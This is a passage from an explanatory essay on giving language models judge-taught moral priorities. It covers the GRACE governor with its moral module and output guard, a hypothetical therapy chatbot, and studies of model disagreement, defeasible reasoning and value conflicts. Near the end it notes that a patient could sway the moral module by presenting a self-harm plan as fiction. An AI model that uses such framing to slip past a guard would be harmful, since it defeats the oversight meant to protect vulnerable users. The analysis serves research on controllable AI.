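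A designer could combine corrections with weights. Alcaraz and colleagues need somebody to draw the graph, and a judge supplies one of its connections each time they give a reason such as "because the person was drowning". After enough corrections, the designer could also use them as training cases for the weights. One careless verdict would then shift a weight slightly instead of reversing a ranking, and two swimmers could count for more than one.

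## Applying judge-taught priorities to language models

A language model receives messages in ordinary words rather than labels, so a system must identify the morally relevant facts in a message before it can apply any rule or weight. Jahn and colleagues address this in GRACE ("Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment"), which puts the robot's kind of moral reasoning around a language model without changing the model itself.

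### Splitting the decision

GRACE divides each decision between three modules. The *moral module* reads the message and works out which types of action are permitted. The *decision module* contains the language model, which proposes a specific action, and the *guard* checks the proposal before it takes effect. With $o$ for the message and $\Phi$ for the list of permitted types,

$$\Phi = \text{Moral}(o), \qquad a' = \text{Decide}(\Phi, o), \qquad a = \text{Guard}(a', \Phi, o).$$

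If the guard rejects the proposed action $a'$, the decision module has to try again.

The moral module selects a type of action for the chatbot, such as "protect the patient's location", rather than a particular sentence or phone call. Thousands of different replies would protect the location, so the language model writes the wording. Jahn and colleagues want this separation because a single trained model mixes being useful with being moral, and nobody can inspect, dispute or test the moral part on its own.

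The rules contain variables. A therapy chatbot might start with a privacy rule and a rule about the patient's wishes:

$$\delta_1 = \text{Private}(X) \to \text{Protect}(X), \qquad \delta_2 = \text{Wish}(X) \to \text{Follow}(X).$$

The moral module fills in $X$ from the conversation, so one privacy rule covers a name, an address and a diagnosis. Rankings carry over to the filled-in rules, but two instances of the same rule are never ranked against each other. If a patient asks the chatbot to be blunt and later to be gentle, the ranking doesn't determine which request to follow.

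### The therapy assistant

In the example of the patient who is going to the park and will hurt themselves, the chatbot starts out ranking the patient's wishes above privacy. The moral module classifies the location as private and finds no request, so it permits only actions that protect the location. The chatbot does nothing, and the guard allows this because it doesn't disclose the location.

After the judge's correction, the moral module adds a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one the message had triggered:

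$$\delta_3 = \text{Foreseeable harm}(X) \to \text{Report}(X), \qquad \delta_1 < \delta_3.$$

| | First message | Same message after the correction | Message that also asks the chatbot not to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recognised | Private location | Private location, foreseeable harm | Private location, foreseeable harm, a wish |
| Permitted types | Protect the location | Report the risk | Report the risk, or follow the wish |
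| What the chatbot does | Nothing | Reports the risk | The language model decides |

In the last case, no judge has decided whether reporting the risk takes priority over the patient's wishes. Jahn and colleagues imagine that the language model proposes a phone call to report it. The guard then checks the call and may reject it if, for example, the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

The first response is oddly passive. A therapist would probably start by asking whether the patient was safe and trying to keep them talking, neither of which would disclose the location. A language model would very likely do the same without any correction. The chatbot is silent in the example so that the judge has something to correct, but a real judge would more often see a reply that was kind and discreet but possibly inadequate.

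The permitted list also loses information. As Jahn and colleagues define it, the guard accepts any action that satisfies at least one type on the list. This works when the types are alternatives, such as reporting and not intervening. But suppose a patient mentions their address and asks not to discuss their family. The chatbot has a duty to respect both, and can easily do so. Yet the guard would accept a reply that keeps the address private but asks about the patient's mother, because it satisfies one type on the list. The robot's shield enforced every obligation in the chosen scenario. GRACE could do the same if the moral module sent a separate set of duties for each proper scenario.

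Privacy also disappears from the list in the last column of the table, because the reporting rule defeats it even if the chatbot decides not to report. A chatbot that respected the patient's wish could then tell a stranger where the patient was without breaking any rule still in force, even though it could stay out of the patient's plan and still keep the location private.

Jahn and colleagues call the therapy assistant a demonstration, but it is hypothetical. They worked out by hand what each module would do, and the example involved no real model, patient or judge. It does establish that the rules and corrections can be written with variables, and that one correction then covers more than one conversation. It only illustrates the harder claim, that the modules could do their jobs on real text. (Jahn and colleagues also say that they don't mean the example as an endorsement of using AI in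 psychotherapy too early.)

### Finding the facts in a message

The robot received a signal from the simulator when somebody was drowning, but a chatbot has to infer danger from sentences such as "you won't have to worry about me after Friday", which may refer to a suicide plan or a new job.

Language models have one advantage over the robot, which can't learn from a correction that cites a fact it has no label for. If a judge cites "foreseeable harm" for the first time, a designer can have a language model check every later message for it. But the phrase is broad enough to cover a patient who plans to get drunk at a wedding, and the new rule would have the chatbot report them.

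Errors are harmful because the ranking treats each recognised fact as certain. Suppose one message in a thousand reveals a real emergency, and the moral module recognises 95 per cent of emergencies but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other messages. If reporting ranks above privacy, then out of 100,000 messages the module would correctly report 95 emergencies and wrongly breach patients' confidentiality about 1,000 times. A therapist who was unsure would ask another question before reporting, and a designer could add that step to the rule.

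The judge's corrections can't repair this kind of error. Suppose the chatbot already has the reporting rule but misses a veiled threat, and the judge says that it should have reported the risk. Reporting was not on the permitted list, so the moral module blames its own rules. It finds that it already has the right one, and nothing in the update makes it better at spotting veiled threats. But the update still ranks reporting above whatever rules the message did trigger, so a failure of recognition can change the chatbot's moral priorities. The module would need to check first whether it had recognised the fact the judge cited. (The judge may also have seen something that the chatbot couldn't.)

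### Deciding what counts as reporting

The guard has the opposite problem, because it starts with a type of action and has to determine whether a particular reply belongs to it. Checking a phone number against a list is easy, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot has reported a risk if it gives the patient the number of a crisis line, or if it calls the emergency services and nobody answers. Jahn and colleagues define a type of action as a condition on a whole course of events, including its effects, whereas the guard has to judge the next step. They accept that this check may be "probabilistic at best" and leave the design of the guard to later work.

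Language models could do the checking, but the evidence suggests that they often disagree with one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's published rules. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48 per cent of the replies as non-compliant, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each marked about 36 per cent. Each pair of models agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of replies. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

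The judges' disagreements were often reasonable. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. One judge accepted it because nothing in it was false, while another objected that leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. A guard told to enforce "be accurate" would have to choose between these interpretations.

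A guard that checks one narrow type of action has an easier task than a judge applying a long document. Even so, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that different models often disagreed about single principles. When two models both thought a principle applied to a pair of replies, they agreed on which reply it favoured 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for a model's agreement with itself. Other models had generated these principles, and many were vague, so a carefully written rule should do better.

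### Why not let the model do the ranking?

If language models must recognise the facts and check the replies, they could also apply the ranking. To do so, they must withdraw a conclusion when a stronger rule defeats it, which some models do badly. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models default rules about made-up things and then revealed further facts one at a time. Because the words were invented, the models could not rely on what they already knew about real things such as penguins.

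In the tests of default rules, when a new fact defeated a conclusion GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model changed its answer only 3.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised in 95 per cent of such cases that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right answer in only 20 per cent. A chatbot with this fault might recognise that the threat of self-harm bears on confidentiality but still keep the secret.

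Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when a new fact supported its earlier conclusion than when the fact defeated it. Extended reasoning reduced the gap to about 1 point. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested, so accuracy is probably becoming a weaker argument for a separate moral module. The better argument is that people can read the module's ranking, dispute it and change it without retraining the model.

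### What a rater's choice leaves out

Developers usually teach language models priorities less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters, who may be people or other models, pick the better of two replies to the same message, and a *reward model* learns to give each reply a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(\text{the rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

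The language model learns to write replies with high scores.

Suppose one reply tells the patient that help is on the way, the other promises to keep the plan secret, and the rater prefers the first. The rater may rank preventing harm above confidentiality, or may have rejected the second reply because it was too long or made a promise the chatbot couldn't keep. The comparison doesn't show which rule took priority. Under GRACE, the judge would have named the rule. As *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out, a rater who faces conflicting principles has to decide which takes priority in that case, even if no official list ranks them.

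Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to recover these hidden rankings from two large collections of comparisons. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o decide which reply each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of comparisons. For those cases, they measured how often one principle, $c$, prevails over another, $c'$:

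$$\text{PS}_{c > c'} = P(\text{the rater picks the reply } c \text{ favours} \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ favour different replies}).$$

Each principle then received a weight, much as chess players get ratings. If preventing harm beats privacy three times out of four, and privacy beats following wishes just as often, the weights imply that preventing harm will beat following wishes nine times out of ten. The transitive closure used for the robot also ranks the first principle in such a chain above the third, but it doesn't give the odds.

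The measure still can't identify the rule a rater followed. With 21 principles, a reply that prevents harm may also be more honest and more polite, and all three principles get credit when a rater picks it. Even when the principles didn't conflict, with at least one favouring a reply and none opposing it, human raters picked the other reply 29 per cent of the time in one collection and 14 per cent in the other. They may have been careless, or they may have cared about something outside the 21 principles. GPT-4o picked the other reply less than 1 per cent of the time, but little can be concluded from this because GPT-4o had also decided what the principles favoured.

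Even a good list of principles doesn't determine what to do. Clifford and colleagues used such lists to predict raters' choices in two ways, by showing a language model the whole list and by counting one vote per principle. Given the same principles, the two methods agreed on 73 per cent of choices, whereas unrelated guesses would agree on about half. The three officers' orders about the heating and the window also needed a method for applying them.

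### Rules that developers publish

Some developers also publish written rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's goals can conflict and instructs its models to follow a chain of command. The levels, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline, and a rule from a higher level prevails. This ranking is fixed and based on authority, whereas the judge in GRACE ranks rules one conflict at a time. If a therapy company's instruction to keep confidences were at the developer level and a rule about preventing serious harm were at the root level, the chatbot would report the risk.

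The chain of command can't settle conflicts between rules at the same level. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) divides the document into 405 rules, 190 of them at the root level. By its count, about a third of all possible pairs of rules share a level, though the two rules in most pairs concern unrelated behaviour.

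A language model searched pairs of related rules for situations in which no reply could satisfy both, taking account of the document's examples and exceptions. It reported 13 candidates, and a manual check confirmed five. In one, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to some code and return only the code, which contains a syntax error. One rule is not to change anything the user didn't ask to have changed, and another is that code should run. OpenAI's staff responded positively and began discussing the five cases. Five is a small number for such a long document, but the search may have missed others.

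Newer documents also discuss how much a model should rely on rules and how much on its own judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a document favouring judgement should, in principle, work better in new circumstances. This seems right for a therapy chatbot, whose designers can't foresee what patients will write. But it leaves the ranking of priorities inside the model, where a patient or regulator can't look it up.

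### How models settle conflicts between values

Researchers therefore have to infer a model's priorities from its behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

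Twelve models answered about 300,000 varied requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. All the models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

Disagreement also helped to locate problems in OpenAI's rules. According to a majority of the three judges, all five of its models broke the rules on 0.7 per cent of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. Some of these cases were real contradictions. For instance, when a request might be either dangerous or part of legitimate research, helping conflicts with the safety rules and refusing conflicts with the rule to assume good intentions. But Xie and colleagues note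 that models can also disagree because of their training, and that a contradiction goes unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way.

A model's priorities also change with how a question is asked. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models on 1,440 questions built from 12 conflicts, such as security versus independence. Compared with the same models' answers to a standard values questionnaire, concern for people close at hand and respect for tradition mattered more in these concrete conflicts for all ten models, while conformity and power mattered less for nine. Demanding an immediate, binding choice raised the priority of security in all ten. A judge who approved a chatbot's stated ranking could therefore find that it follows a different one with a patient in crisis.

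Instructions had a larger effect. Two of the models, when told to treat a single value as supreme, put that value first in all 20 tests. This is partly obedience, since a model that argues for power on request hasn't necessarily changed its priorities, but patients can also give a model instructions.

It may become possible to read a model's priorities from its internal activity. In *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), measurements of this activity in five models partly predicted how they would resolve conflicts between pairs of values not used to build the predictor. Changing the activity in one small model also shifted its trade-offs. The predictions were less reliable for some values than for others, so they can't yet replace a ranking that people can read.

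A ranking in a separate moral module would stay the same if a patient told the chatbot to value loyalty above everything else. The patient could still influence which facts the module recognised, for example by describing the plan to go to the park as a scene from a novel.
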